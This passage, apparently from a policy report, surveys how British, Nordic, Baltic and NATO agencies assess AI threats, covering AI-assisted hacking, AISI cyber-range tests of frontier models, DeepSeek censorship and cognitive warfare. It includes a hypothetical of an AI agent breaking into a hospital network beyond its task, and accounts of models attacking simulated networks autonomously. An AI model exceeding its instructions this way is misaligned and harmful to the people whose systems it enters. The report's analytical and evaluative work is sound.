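The strategy is more concrete about escalation. It warned that machines reacting to one another at high speed, with less human control, could create "spirals of violence". It also promised to keep Britain's nuclear weapons under human political control, however the country uses AI. This reduced human control resembles the passive form of loss of control, but the ministry mainly had in mind a crisis between states, and proposed codes of conduct and talks with other governments. The introduction to the 2025 review describes systems that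 decide "at machine-speed" as part of how modern forces fight. The forewords by the prime minister, the defence secretary and the reviewers do not mention AGI, catastrophic risk or loss of control. The ministry covers longer-range questions in its foresight series, *Global Strategic Trends*.

Of these documents, only JSP 936 contains a firm rule on catastrophic risk. If "catastrophic risks are present", staff must safely halt an AI system's development or use until they can manage the risks. This counts as action on the four-step scale, but staff would have to decide for themselves what is catastrophic. Like NATO's governability principle, the rule also relies on staff noticing the danger in time and on the system stopping when told to.

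Testing could show whether that assumption holds for a particular model. In the 2026 letter, the Ministry of Defence committed to exploring ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute. The institute already studies whether models undermine human control, so it could include such tests. The letter contains no request for them and lists this evaluation work under the heading "System Advantage".

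## European intelligence services: AI as a tool of known adversaries

The intelligence services of northern Europe mostly still see Russia, China, Iran, terrorists and criminals as the threat, and AI as a tool that helps these adversaries do what they already do, faster and with fewer people.

Norway's domestic security service, PST, clearly treats AI as a tool of known adversaries. In its *National Threat Assessment 2026*, published in February 2026, PST expected foreign states to attack Norwegian organisations that year in cyber operations where AI "plays a key role". It named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of countries that hack Norwegian targets. Computer Weekly similarly read the reports of Norway's three security agencies as describing known adversaries that AI had made more formidable.

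### Why the services start with the adversary

PST defines a threat as an intention that could lead to harm, held by an actor capable of causing it. It classes weaknesses in the victim's defences separately, as vulnerabilities. Under these definitions, an AI model is not a threat unless it has intentions of its own, but it can make someone who already means harm more capable or create a vulnerability in the organisation that uses it.

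There are good practical reasons to focus on adversaries rather than their tools. Intentions change more slowly than tools, and PST expected the overall interests and activities of foreign states in Norway to stay the same in 2026. A transport company that knows Russia wants to disrupt deliveries to Ukraine can guard the right warehouses and computers, whatever software Russian officers use. Governments can also act against a known adversary directly. Since 2022, Norway has reduced the number of Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, tightened entry rules for Russians and closed most of its ports to Russian ships.

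PST said these measures forced the Russian services to find other methods, and it expected more hacking, influence operations and online recruitment of sources. AI could help with all three. Russia's interest in AI may therefore come partly from having lost officers on the ground, which an intelligence service would miss if it studied only the technology.

Adversaries are also becoming more capable for reasons that do not depend on AI. PST attributes much of the growth in China's hacking capacity to commercial contractors who work for its intelligence services. Chinese law also requires researchers to report any software flaw they discover to the authorities within two days, which gives Chinese hackers a steady supply of flaws to exploit.

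The best argument for the services' view is that it matches the cases they find. In those cases, the services describe people who work for a government or a movement, and they often do not mention AI.

### Spies and hackers

Many hacking operations begin with social engineering, which means deceiving a person. PST describes how Iranian hackers use it against dissidents and human rights activists in Norway. A hacker poses as a journalist, contacts an activist and often proposes an online meeting. After a long exchange, the activist downloads malicious software or gives away a password, and the hacker uses the resulting access to collect information about the activist's contacts.

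The conversation is the slowest part of this operation. A language model could write it in fluent Norwegian or Persian and keep dozens of similar conversations going at once. PST expects AI to help with this kind of work, because fake pictures, video, text and audio can make a false identity more believable. But PST does not mention AI in its accounts of the Iranian operations or of the North Korean software developers who used forged documents to get remote jobs with Western companies. The developers' salaries may help to pay for North Korea's weapons programmes.

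A long-term spy inside an institution is harder to replace with AI. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025) describes Jian Guo, an aide to a German member of the European Parliament. In September 2025 a court sentenced him to four years and nine months in prison. He had passed confidential information on parliamentary negotiations to a Chinese intelligence service for more than four years, and had spied on Chinese dissidents in Germany. AI might have helped him sort or translate papers, but he could get them only because people trusted him.

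The services expect AI to make more difference to the technical side of hacking. PST writes that hackers can use AI at all stages of a data breach and so need fewer people. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) cites numerous reports that attackers already do so, from planning to execution. It adds that AI-written code has got past traditional antivirus software in documented cases, but does not identify any.

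The hacking cases that the services identify are more conventional. A Chinese group called Salt Typhoon broke into vulnerable network devices in Norwegian organisations, and PST uses the case to show the importance of private contractors. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service reports that another Chinese group, APT31, had access to the Czech foreign ministry from 2022 and collected information on foreign policy. Neither service mentions AI in these cases, but this is weak evidence that the hackers did not use it, because investigators can often see which device an intruder entered through but not whether a person or a model wrote the code.

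Finnish reports give a better idea of how much AI use officials had observed by mid-2026. In its monthly *Cyber weather* bulletin for April, the Finnish cyber security centre (NCSC-FI, 2026) said it knew of "only isolated cases" involving AI-generated audio and video, although the use of AI in fraud seemed to be rising. The use of AI to find and exploit software flaws had become a major topic of discussion that month. In June the centre's parent agency, Traficom (2026), listed AI-assisted attacks among its key concerns but still called the overall situation stable.

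The Norwegian forecast was therefore reasonable, but the Finnish observations did not yet confirm that AI played a key role. The Norwegian reports also date from early in the year, before several more generations of frontier models were released. Britain's NCSC has since examined the effect of those models in much more detail.

### Sabotage, terrorism and biological weapons

PST thinks Russian intelligence may see a benefit in sabotaging targets in Norway, most likely property and transport links that support Ukraine. Such operations in Europe often rely on proxies, people with no formal tie to the Russian state. PST does not mention AI in its discussion of sabotage. Its most relevant case is a pro-Russian group's 2025 hack of a Norwegian dam. The hack was unsophisticated and could not have done much damage, but it attracted wide attention after the group publicised it on social media.

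A group like that could gain more from AI than a skilled state service would. It already had a motive and an audience but seems to have lacked expertise. If a model could supply that expertise, the same people might do real damage in their next attack. This is uplift in the ordinary sense, and an assessment based on intention and capability can easily account for it.

PST takes a similar position on terrorism. It says Islamist extremists may use chatbots to plan attacks, and right-wing extremists may use AI tools mainly to gather information. It sees an "even chance" that each movement will attempt a terrorist attack in Norway during 2026, but it says only that terrorists "may" use AI, a word that is not on its five-step probability scale. It expects attackers to keep using knives, guns, home-made bombs and, for Islamists, vehicles.

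*Focus 2026* (2026), from the Norwegian Intelligence Service, the country's foreign intelligence agency, describes the gravest use of AI. Combined with modern biotechnology and large datasets, AI makes it possible to design new poisons and microorganisms with chosen properties. AI tools could produce recipes for poisons that standard analysis would not detect, and a buyer could then order the poisons from commercial suppliers. A state could also use AI to search genetic data for traits found only in its intended targets, and might aim to build a weapon that harms only certain people or crops.

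The Norwegian Intelligence Service gives no probability for any of this and describes no case, but it explains how the danger might arise. On the four-step scale, it has therefore assessed a form of misuse that could become catastrophic. It discusses the danger right after Russia's and China's existing ability to make such weapons, and mentions that Chinese institutes linked to the armed forces have spent years identifying and testing highly toxic substances. Its focus on states is understandable because they have the laboratories, but a poison that anyone can order from a commercial supplier would also be within reach of people without a laboratory, and an intelligence service might never have heard of them.

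### Propaganda

AI helps propagandists most where human translators are scarce. Only a small share of Islamist extremist propaganda is available in Norwegian, but PST expects terrorist organisations and their supporters to use AI to translate material and make pictures and videos, and it expects some of their material to appear in Norwegian. Producing propaganda in Norwegian would previously have been hard to justify for a movement with few supporters in Norway.

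The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service documents one of the few cases in these reports in which AI is central. It writes that AI-generated fake news influenced election campaigns in Moldova and Ireland "by creating panic over fabricated events". It does not identify who made the material or explain how it measured the influence. The case shows that people have used AI this way, but not that the fake news changed votes.

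### Stolen technology

The services also see AI as something that adversaries want to acquire. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service lists it with quantum technology and biotechnology among the fields China considers strategically important. It calls China's efforts to obtain foreign knowledge the greatest threat to Danish research, innovation and technology. The service describes a process with four stages:

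1. Party bodies, state organisations, universities and companies in China decide what technology the country needs.
2. They turn to people and organisations abroad, including Chinese companies, investors, hackers, intelligence agencies and associations of Chinese citizens.
3. These look for experts to attract, sources to recruit, companies to invest in and computer systems to enter.
4. Experts and companies move some of their work to China through talent programmes, research agreements and joint ventures, while hackers and intelligence agencies steal what they cannot get openly.

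Much of this technology transfer is legal, which makes it difficult to stop. For example, a Danish university could work with a civilian Chinese university on image recognition and publish all the results. According to the Danish Defence Intelligence Service, many Chinese universities are legally required to work with the armed forces, so the same research might later improve a drone's aim without anyone having stolen anything. The service also describes cases that are more clearly criminal, but they involve foreign policy, the European Parliament and Western military movements, not AI research.

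Physical goods travel by more roundabout routes. The Norwegian Intelligence Service describes networks of buyers who hide a product's real destination by using European companies, or firms in free-trade areas such as those of the United Arab Emirates. Norway's navigation, maritime and communications equipment is especially sought after. PST advises exporters to be suspicious of a customer with no website, or of an order that names a shipping company as the final user. The Swedish Security Service's 2025–2026 assessment has a separate section on what it calls "extensive unlawful technology procurement". Finland's security and intelligence service, Supo, has warned of Russian and Chinese cyber espionage against technology companies and research institutions, according to The Record's *Finnish intelligence warns of persistent cyber espionage from Russia, China*.

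The Danish Defence Intelligence Service thinks a global economic crisis would be highly likely if China and the United States fought over Taiwan, partly because of the island's key position in making advanced computer chips. AI data centres depend on these chips.

In the same assessment, from December 2025, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service expected that China could build a quantum computer able to break current encryption within 10 to 15 years. The forecast aged quickly, because it treated this as a danger from quantum technology and a year later Rutte warned about AI and encryption.

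### DeepSeek and other Chinese models

European officials also warn about AI models that China makes available to everyone. In the most detailed example, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and published the results in *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*.

DeepSeek described older events, such as Estonia's return to independence in 1991, in fairly neutral terms, but it was evasive on more recent subjects. In 2023 China's ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, said on French television that former Soviet republics had no effective status under international law. When the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service asked about his remarks, DeepSeek did not discuss them and often replied that it could not answer. Western models gave detailed summaries of the interview and of the Baltic states' reactions. When asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine,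 DeepSeek gave an answer that consisted of about 80% Chinese official positions, although the question had not mentioned China. It would not answer a question about whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha.

The examples are convincing evidence of censorship, but the service's conclusion that Beijing uses DeepSeek to give Western readers a distorted view of the world is less convincing. Chinese companies have to censor their products at home, and a model built to satisfy Chinese censors might give the same answers abroad even if no official had thought about Estonian readers. Whatever the motive, an Estonian student who relies on the chatbot would still miss the omitted facts. The service also does not state how many questions it asked, which version of the model it used or whether it repeated the tests.

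Other European work supports the basic finding. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, describes the Estonian test as one of three recent assessments of Chinese models, along with an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome and a study funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. In these assessments, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi have content controls that go well beyond China's domestic political sensitivities.

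Data collection is a separate risk. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) notes in *Cyber menu 2025* that DeepSeek's terms of use allow the company to collect data, train its models on them and share them with other service providers. Chinese law also obliges DeepSeek to share data with the government and intelligence agencies. RIA acknowledges that people still use the models because they are powerful, relatively open, cheap and fast. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can keep its data away from China, but it may still get censored answers because the censorship can be part of the model.

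### Changing concerns between editions

Chinese AI had become a prominent subject for Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service by 2026, when its annual report included four pages on DeepSeek and three more on the risks of using AI at work. ERR News' *10 takeaways from Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service report 2025* (2025) summarises the previous edition's chapter on China. It mentions China's limited support for Russia and its use of scientific cooperation to acquire Western technology, but not AI. A short news summary could easily have left out a passage on AI. But DeepSeek only became widely known in January 2025, so the service had little time to study it for that edition.

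The Danish Defence Intelligence Service wrote in December 2025 that the United States was using its economic and technological strength as a means of power, "also against allies and partners". It added that the United States no longer ruled out military force, even against allies. High North News' *Denmark Sees US As Potential Security Concern* reports that no Danish intelligence agency had previously labelled the United States a potential security concern in an annual report.

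The Danish sentence is about technology in general, not AI specifically. But it includes dependence on American technology in an intelligence assessment, and American companies make many of the AI models that Europeans use. PST warns about Chinese technology in critical infrastructure but does not mention dependence on American technology. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judged DeepSeek against Western models.

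PST's assessment also does not mention AGI or loss of control. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, in its chapter on AI risks, sorts the main dangers into five types: data leaks, faulty training, cyberattacks, misinformation and manipulation. It includes neither AGI nor loss of control. The service uses "manipulation" to mean AI that influences people's decisions and emotions, and its main example is Cambridge Analytica, a 2018 scandal over the profiling of voters.

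### A threat without an adversary

If services judge only adversaries, nobody may be responsible for a danger that has none. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Norwegian hospital's network to get information it needs for its task. Nobody told it to do so, and nobody at the company wanted it to happen. Norway has three bodies that might deal with this:

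| Body | Its task | What it could do about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Intelligence Service | Warn of external threats | Warn the government if it learned of the danger abroad |
| PST | Prevent and investigate crimes that threaten national security | Find out whether a person or a state was behind the break-in |
| Norwegian National Security Authority | Help organisations protect themselves; detect and coordinate the response to serious cyber operations | Detect the intrusion and help to stop it |

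Norway could therefore respond, since the National Security Authority's warning system can detect a break-in whatever the intruder's motive. Warning of the danger beforehand is harder. The authority publishes its own annual risk assessment, but PST explains that the authority judges Norway's vulnerabilities in light of the threats the two intelligence services describe. If those services leave out AI that acts on its own, the threat picture the authority uses will lack it too. PST also tells organisations to consider other kinds of "adverse events" for themselves, but a hospital, for example, is poorly placed to estimate how often AI agents exceed their instructions.

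The services already write about accidents, so their approach is more flexible than this objection suggests. The Norwegian Intelligence Service assesses that if Russia's nuclear-powered Skyfall missile crashed during a test, it would cause local radioactive emissions and raise radiation for a few kilometres around, which Russia would not intend. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service explains why ships in the Baltic Sea are prone to accidentally dragging their anchors across cables, which readers need to know before they blame sabotage. An intelligence service could assess an accident with a Chinese or Russian AI system in the same way.

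They also recognise that people who act for a state do not always do what it wants. Using criminal gangs can reduce Iran's control over an operation, and PST warns that the effects may be greater than Iran intended. Some Chinese contractors break into systems on their own initiative and then try to sell the access. An analyst could treat an AI agent that goes beyond its orders as another unreliable proxy, at least if a hostile state sent it.

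The objection is strongest for AI that belongs to a friendly company or to the government itself. Major General Pekka Turunen, the intelligence chief, wrote in the Finnish Defence Command's *Finnish Military Intelligence Review* (2026) that military intelligence will not be able to manage the future flood of information without using AI extensively. If such a system wrongly discarded reports of Russian troop movements, the service might conclude that the border was quiet and not notice the error.

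The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service advises organisations to test models before use, record and monitor their outputs, restrict their access to sensitive systems and keep high-risk systems under continuous human oversight. It proposes these measures to protect secrets and prevent errors and cyberattacks, but most of them would also make it easier to notice and stop an AI system that was acting on its own.

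## Cyber agencies: frontier models as a change in attack and defence

Cyber agencies publish the most precise allied judgements on AI. They mostly agree with the European intelligence services that adversaries' goals have not changed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was "unlikely" to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but "highly likely" to make those actors faster and more efficient. British officials also test the models themselves, and in 2026 the results improved faster than forecast.

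### How AI shortens the time to defend

Much hacking exploits mistakes in software, and it usually involves a race between attackers and the people who fix those mistakes:

1. Someone finds a flaw in a program's code or settings.
2. An attacker writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Many flaws are useless to an attacker, so this step also shows which ones matter.
3. The software's maker learns of the flaw and publishes a fix, called a patch. Until then, the flaw is a "zero-day", and users have no patch to install.
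4. Every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch. Publication also alerts attackers to the flaw, and they search for organisations that haven't installed the patch yet.

Suppose a company releases a patch for its remote-access software on a Monday. A hospital that uses the software tests the patch for a few days, because a faulty one could shut down its patient records, and installs it on Friday. If attackers need two weeks to write an exploit, the hospital is safe. If an AI model can write the exploit in a day, the hospital is exposed from Tuesday to Friday, even though its staff worked as fast as before.

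In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC wrote that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days. It judged that AI would "almost certainly" shorten this time further.

Software makers also use AI to find flaws, so they publish more patches. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Each patch makes the software safer, but the organisations that use the software have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

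### Three British assessments

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, the NCSC's first assessment, judged in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. The NCSC expected AI to help most with social engineering, such as writing convincing emails to steal passwords. In the assessment's table of expected gains, novice criminals would get "significant uplift" in social engineering, from a low base, while even the most capable states would get only "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after breaking in.

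The analysts thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and they made no judgement about fully automated attacks. They also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period. The glossary gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an example of transformative AI and calls it a hypothetical concept. On the four-step scale, the NCSC therefore named AGI but set it aside so that it could make a forecast. It warned, however, that a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and zero-day exploits.

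By May 2025 the NCSC's main concern had moved from AI that helps attackers deceive people to AI that helps them find and exploit software flaws, which it judged would "highly likely" be the most significant development. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. It saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for defence by then, so it expected a divide between organisations that kept pace and a large number that did not.

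This second assessment judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely" to be developed in the period to 2027, and that skilled hackers would need to stay involved. It dropped the earlier assumption about transformative AI and did not mention AGI, stating instead that "technical surprise is likely".

The third assessment, from autumn 2026, looks ahead to 2028. The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, covers the same period. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, the NCSC considered it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states would routinely use AI in cyber operations. It named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and judged it "highly likely" that China intended to do so.

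Headlines and summaries soon changed the exact wording. The headline of the press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, said that the UK was "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, without giving a probability. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) used "will" in its headline and "likely" in its summary, which is a step below "highly likely" on the British yardstick.

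### What Mythos changed

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software, and allied governments were soon arguing over who else could use it.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. One was a set of short puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed any task before April 2025.

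The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from beginning to end. In "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later a newer version finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. AISI built "Cooling Tower" to test attacks on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

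These ranges were easy targets in some respects, because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had been given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours in one of the tests American officials ran themselves. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyber security agency CISA were testing Mythos for both defence and digital espionage.

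Some specialists thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The research group Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separated the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Records of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

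Still, the change in exploit writing changed what officials tested for. In 2024 British analysts graded how much AI would help a hacker with each part of an attack. After Mythos, AISI was measuring whether a model could carry out the whole attack. It expected undefended networks to become too easy to show differences between the best models, so it began building harder networks with advice from the NCSC.

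### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from the hardest of these ranges, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike earlier ranges, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

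AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's median cost was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

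The test had several limits. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, and the range had no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance.

The NCSC responded the same day with a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fell short of official security standards. That phrase is less exact than the NCSC's formal assessments, because "possible" has no range on the yardstick. The NCSC advised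 organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### How the forecasts have held up

| Forecast | Probability given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks by early 2026 (made in 2024) | Almost certain | Hard to confirm from public figures |
| More advanced uses do not arrive before 2025 (2024) | Likely, since the NCSC called their arrival unlikely | Probably right |
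| Finding and exploiting flaws is the most significant development (2025) | Highly likely | Right so far |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws faster (2025) | Almost certain | Plausible; the NCSC now advises patching within hours |
| Only highly capable states get the full benefit in the near term (2025) | No probability word | Looks outdated |
| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 (2025) | Unlikely | Achieved in simulations without defenders |

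The analysts predicted what would change more accurately than how fast. They identified exploit writing as the important area almost a year before Mythos, but they expected skilled people to remain necessary until 2027. In December 2026, models attacked a fairly secure simulated network without human help. AI agents had also broken into real systems during the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. There is still no clear public case of a fully automated, advanced attack on a network with active defenders, so the forecast about skilled people could still prove right.

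Even if the forecast proves wrong, that would not prove that the analysts reasoned badly, because calling such attacks "unlikely" left roughly a three in ten chance that they would happen. Their judgement that only highly capable states would benefit fully has held up less well, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a commercial product and a criminal who got past its safeguards would need very little money to use it.

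The forecast of more attacks is hard to check because incident totals don't record how many attackers used AI. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's incident team received 1,831 reports and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to Constantin. Most successful attacks still relied on familiar methods, including stolen passwords and known flaws in internet-facing systems. Officials said in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws.

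In early December, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled", according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*. Some services were still offline a week after the attack. "AI-enabled" could mean anything from an email written by a chatbot to a largely automated break-in.

### When the ability spreads

OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse dangerous requests and close a suspicious customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model cannot, because it publishes the numbers that make the model work, and anyone can download and run it. Users can also retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, so AISI's tests with safeguards off may be a better guide to what criminals could eventually do than to what they can do with commercial models now.

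AISI's work suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies. The NCSC therefore expects that open models will probably reach a comparable level of hacking ability during 2027. If the gap holds, they could match the best models of November 2026 by spring 2027. This forecast covers a shorter period than the NCSC's usual two years or more, so organisations have unusually little time to replace old equipment.

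### Warnings from the Five Eyes and the NSA

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on 22 June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They warned that AI would transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), called the statement rare and noted that the agencies presented cyber risk as a matter for company leaders as well as technical staff.

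The agencies were right about how fast the technology was advancing, since two models solved Zero Energy a little over five months later. Their view of the consequences has less support so far, because no matching rise in attacks had appeared by November. The United States also signed the statement, so on this subject at least, it and its closest intelligence partners used the same words.

In early December, the NSA and people in the AI industry warned that rapid progress in AI could undermine the digital defences of banks, governments and essential services, according to Gulf News.

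If an AI system found a fast solution to one of the mathematical problems behind encryption, every system that relied on that problem would be exposed at once, and spies could read messages they had intercepted years earlier. A flaw in one program, by contrast, affects only that program's users, and its maker can usually patch it. The quantum-resistant encryption that the NSA recommends relies on different problems, so moving to it would help if AI broke the older methods. But nobody has proved that the newer problems are hard, and an AI system good at mathematics might solve one of those as well.

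### Using frontier models for defence

The British government has started to use frontier models on its own networks. Two pilots helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The NCSC's annual review describes a trial called Project DROMOS, which officials planned to run for four weeks and then extended to live government systems. It found hundreds of potential problems, some critical. These totals suggest that the models are useful, but they don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited or how many the government would have found anyway.

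The NCSC plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks.

The NCSC is also working with AISI on how to respond to serious incidents caused by AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. When the Cabinet Office announced this work in October, it named loss of control among the risks it wanted to address. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 assessments did not mention loss of control.

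### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The NCSC has published arguments for both answers. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An exploit either works or fails, so an attacker's AI gets a clear signal and can try again after a failure. Defensive AI has no such clear signal and has to act on systems that people are using. A wrong firewall rule could stop a business as completely as an attack would. Chismon concluded that a person must weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it, which slows defenders down.

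Six weeks later, the NCSC wrote in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own their networks, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an intruder has to learn all this from scratch. But the review also warned that defenders would need investment and discipline to benefit. This makes the review easier to reconcile with Chismon's view, since it describes what defenders could achieve, while Chismon was mainly describing what they can safely automate now.

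The record number of patches, with no matching rise in known attacks, looks encouraging for defenders. But attackers may need more time, and the most capable models are still behind safeguards or restricted to selected users. Some espionage may also have gone undetected.

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders probably depends on the organisation. A large software company can use AI to find flaws before it releases a product, leaving fewer for attackers to find. A hospital with old equipment that the maker no longer supports gets no patches for it, however many flaws AI finds. The NCSC forecast this divide in 2025, and most of the evidence since then is consistent with it.

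To help settle the dispute, researchers could measure how soon after a patch's release the first attacks arrive, and how many organisations have installed the patch by then. If attacks speed up more than installation does, attackers are gaining an advantage. AISI could also repeat the Zero Energy test with a security team, or defensive AI agents, watching the network. It said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

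The spread of open models in 2027 will be a harder test of the NCSC's confidence in defenders, because attackers will no longer need to get past a company's safeguards. That confidence will look justified if successful attacks on promptly patched organisations remain rare after that.

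## NATO's cognitive warfare concept and AI-enabled influence

NATO's military planners believe that adversaries attack how people in allied countries think, as well as their computers and territory. They call this cognitive warfare and expect AI to make it cheaper and more precise. In *Cognitive Warfare*, Vandier (2025), the head of Allied Command Transformation, called it "the defining security challenge of our time". Two large experiments from 2026 support only part of this fear. AI was more persuasive than trained professionals in open conversation, but it barely changed people's opinions when it argued covertly.

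### What the term covers

NATO defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority". It includes coordinated military and civilian activities, in peace and war, that aim to gain and protect an advantage in how people think and decide.

In *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, and Peter Clarke, one of the main writers of NATO's strategic communications doctrine, compare cognitive warfare with older terms. In their example, an army bombards enemy troops and also sends them leaflets and online posts to convince them that their commanders have abandoned them.

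- Propaganda: The leaflets and posts, which are a way of delivering an idea.
- Psychological operations: The capability that writes the messages and gets them to those soldiers.
- Information operations: The staff function that chooses the intended effect and coordinates everything behind it, including the bombardment.
- Strategic communications: The doctrine and function that govern whether the army should do this at all.

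Disinformation is deliberately false material. The army in the example may not need any, because the commanders might really have fled.

Krewson and Clarke regard all of these as tools for cognitive warfare, and physical force can be another. For example, destroying a bridge is part of cognitive warfare if the commander's main aim is to make local people lose faith in their government, but if the aim is to cut a supply route, that loss of faith is a side effect.

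Whether an attack counts as cognitive warfare therefore depends on the attacker's intent, which defenders can seldom see. An analyst who finds thousands of angry posts after a power cut may not know whether a foreign state cut the power to undermine trust in the government, cut it for another reason, or only exploited an accident.

NATO staff also treat machines as targets of cognitive warfare. *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (Krewson, 2025) describes the deliberate targeting of "human and machine cognition". An adversary can mislead people by corrupting the data used by software they rely on, such as a program that sorts reports for a headquarters or a chatbot that answers voters' questions.

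### From a study to an approved concept

Allied Command Transformation's Innovation Hub began to explore cognitive warfare in 2020. It suggested that NATO consider a sixth domain of operations, the "Human Domain", alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. NATO has not recognised a sixth domain, according to *Cognitive Warfare*, a report from the alliance's Chief Scientist. In June 2021 France hosted the first NATO scientific meeting on the subject, in Bordeaux, and the Science and Technology Organization published the proceedings, also titled *Cognitive Warfare* (2022).

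The organisation made cognitive warfare a strategic research challenge in 2022. By April 2025 it had set up 20 research activities with more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. Only six of the activities are open to the public.

Allied Command Transformation was meanwhile writing the military concept at the request of NATO's Military Committee. Its three research workshops in 2022 drew 167 people from 20 NATO countries, other NATO bodies and industry, according to the command's *Workshop* (2022). The concept was still in development in July 2024, when the command's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) presented it as a defence against disinformation. In September 2026 Krewson and Clarke called it "recently approved" but did not name the body that approved it.

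| Text | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation Hub study | 2020 | A study; NATO has not adopted its "Human Domain" |
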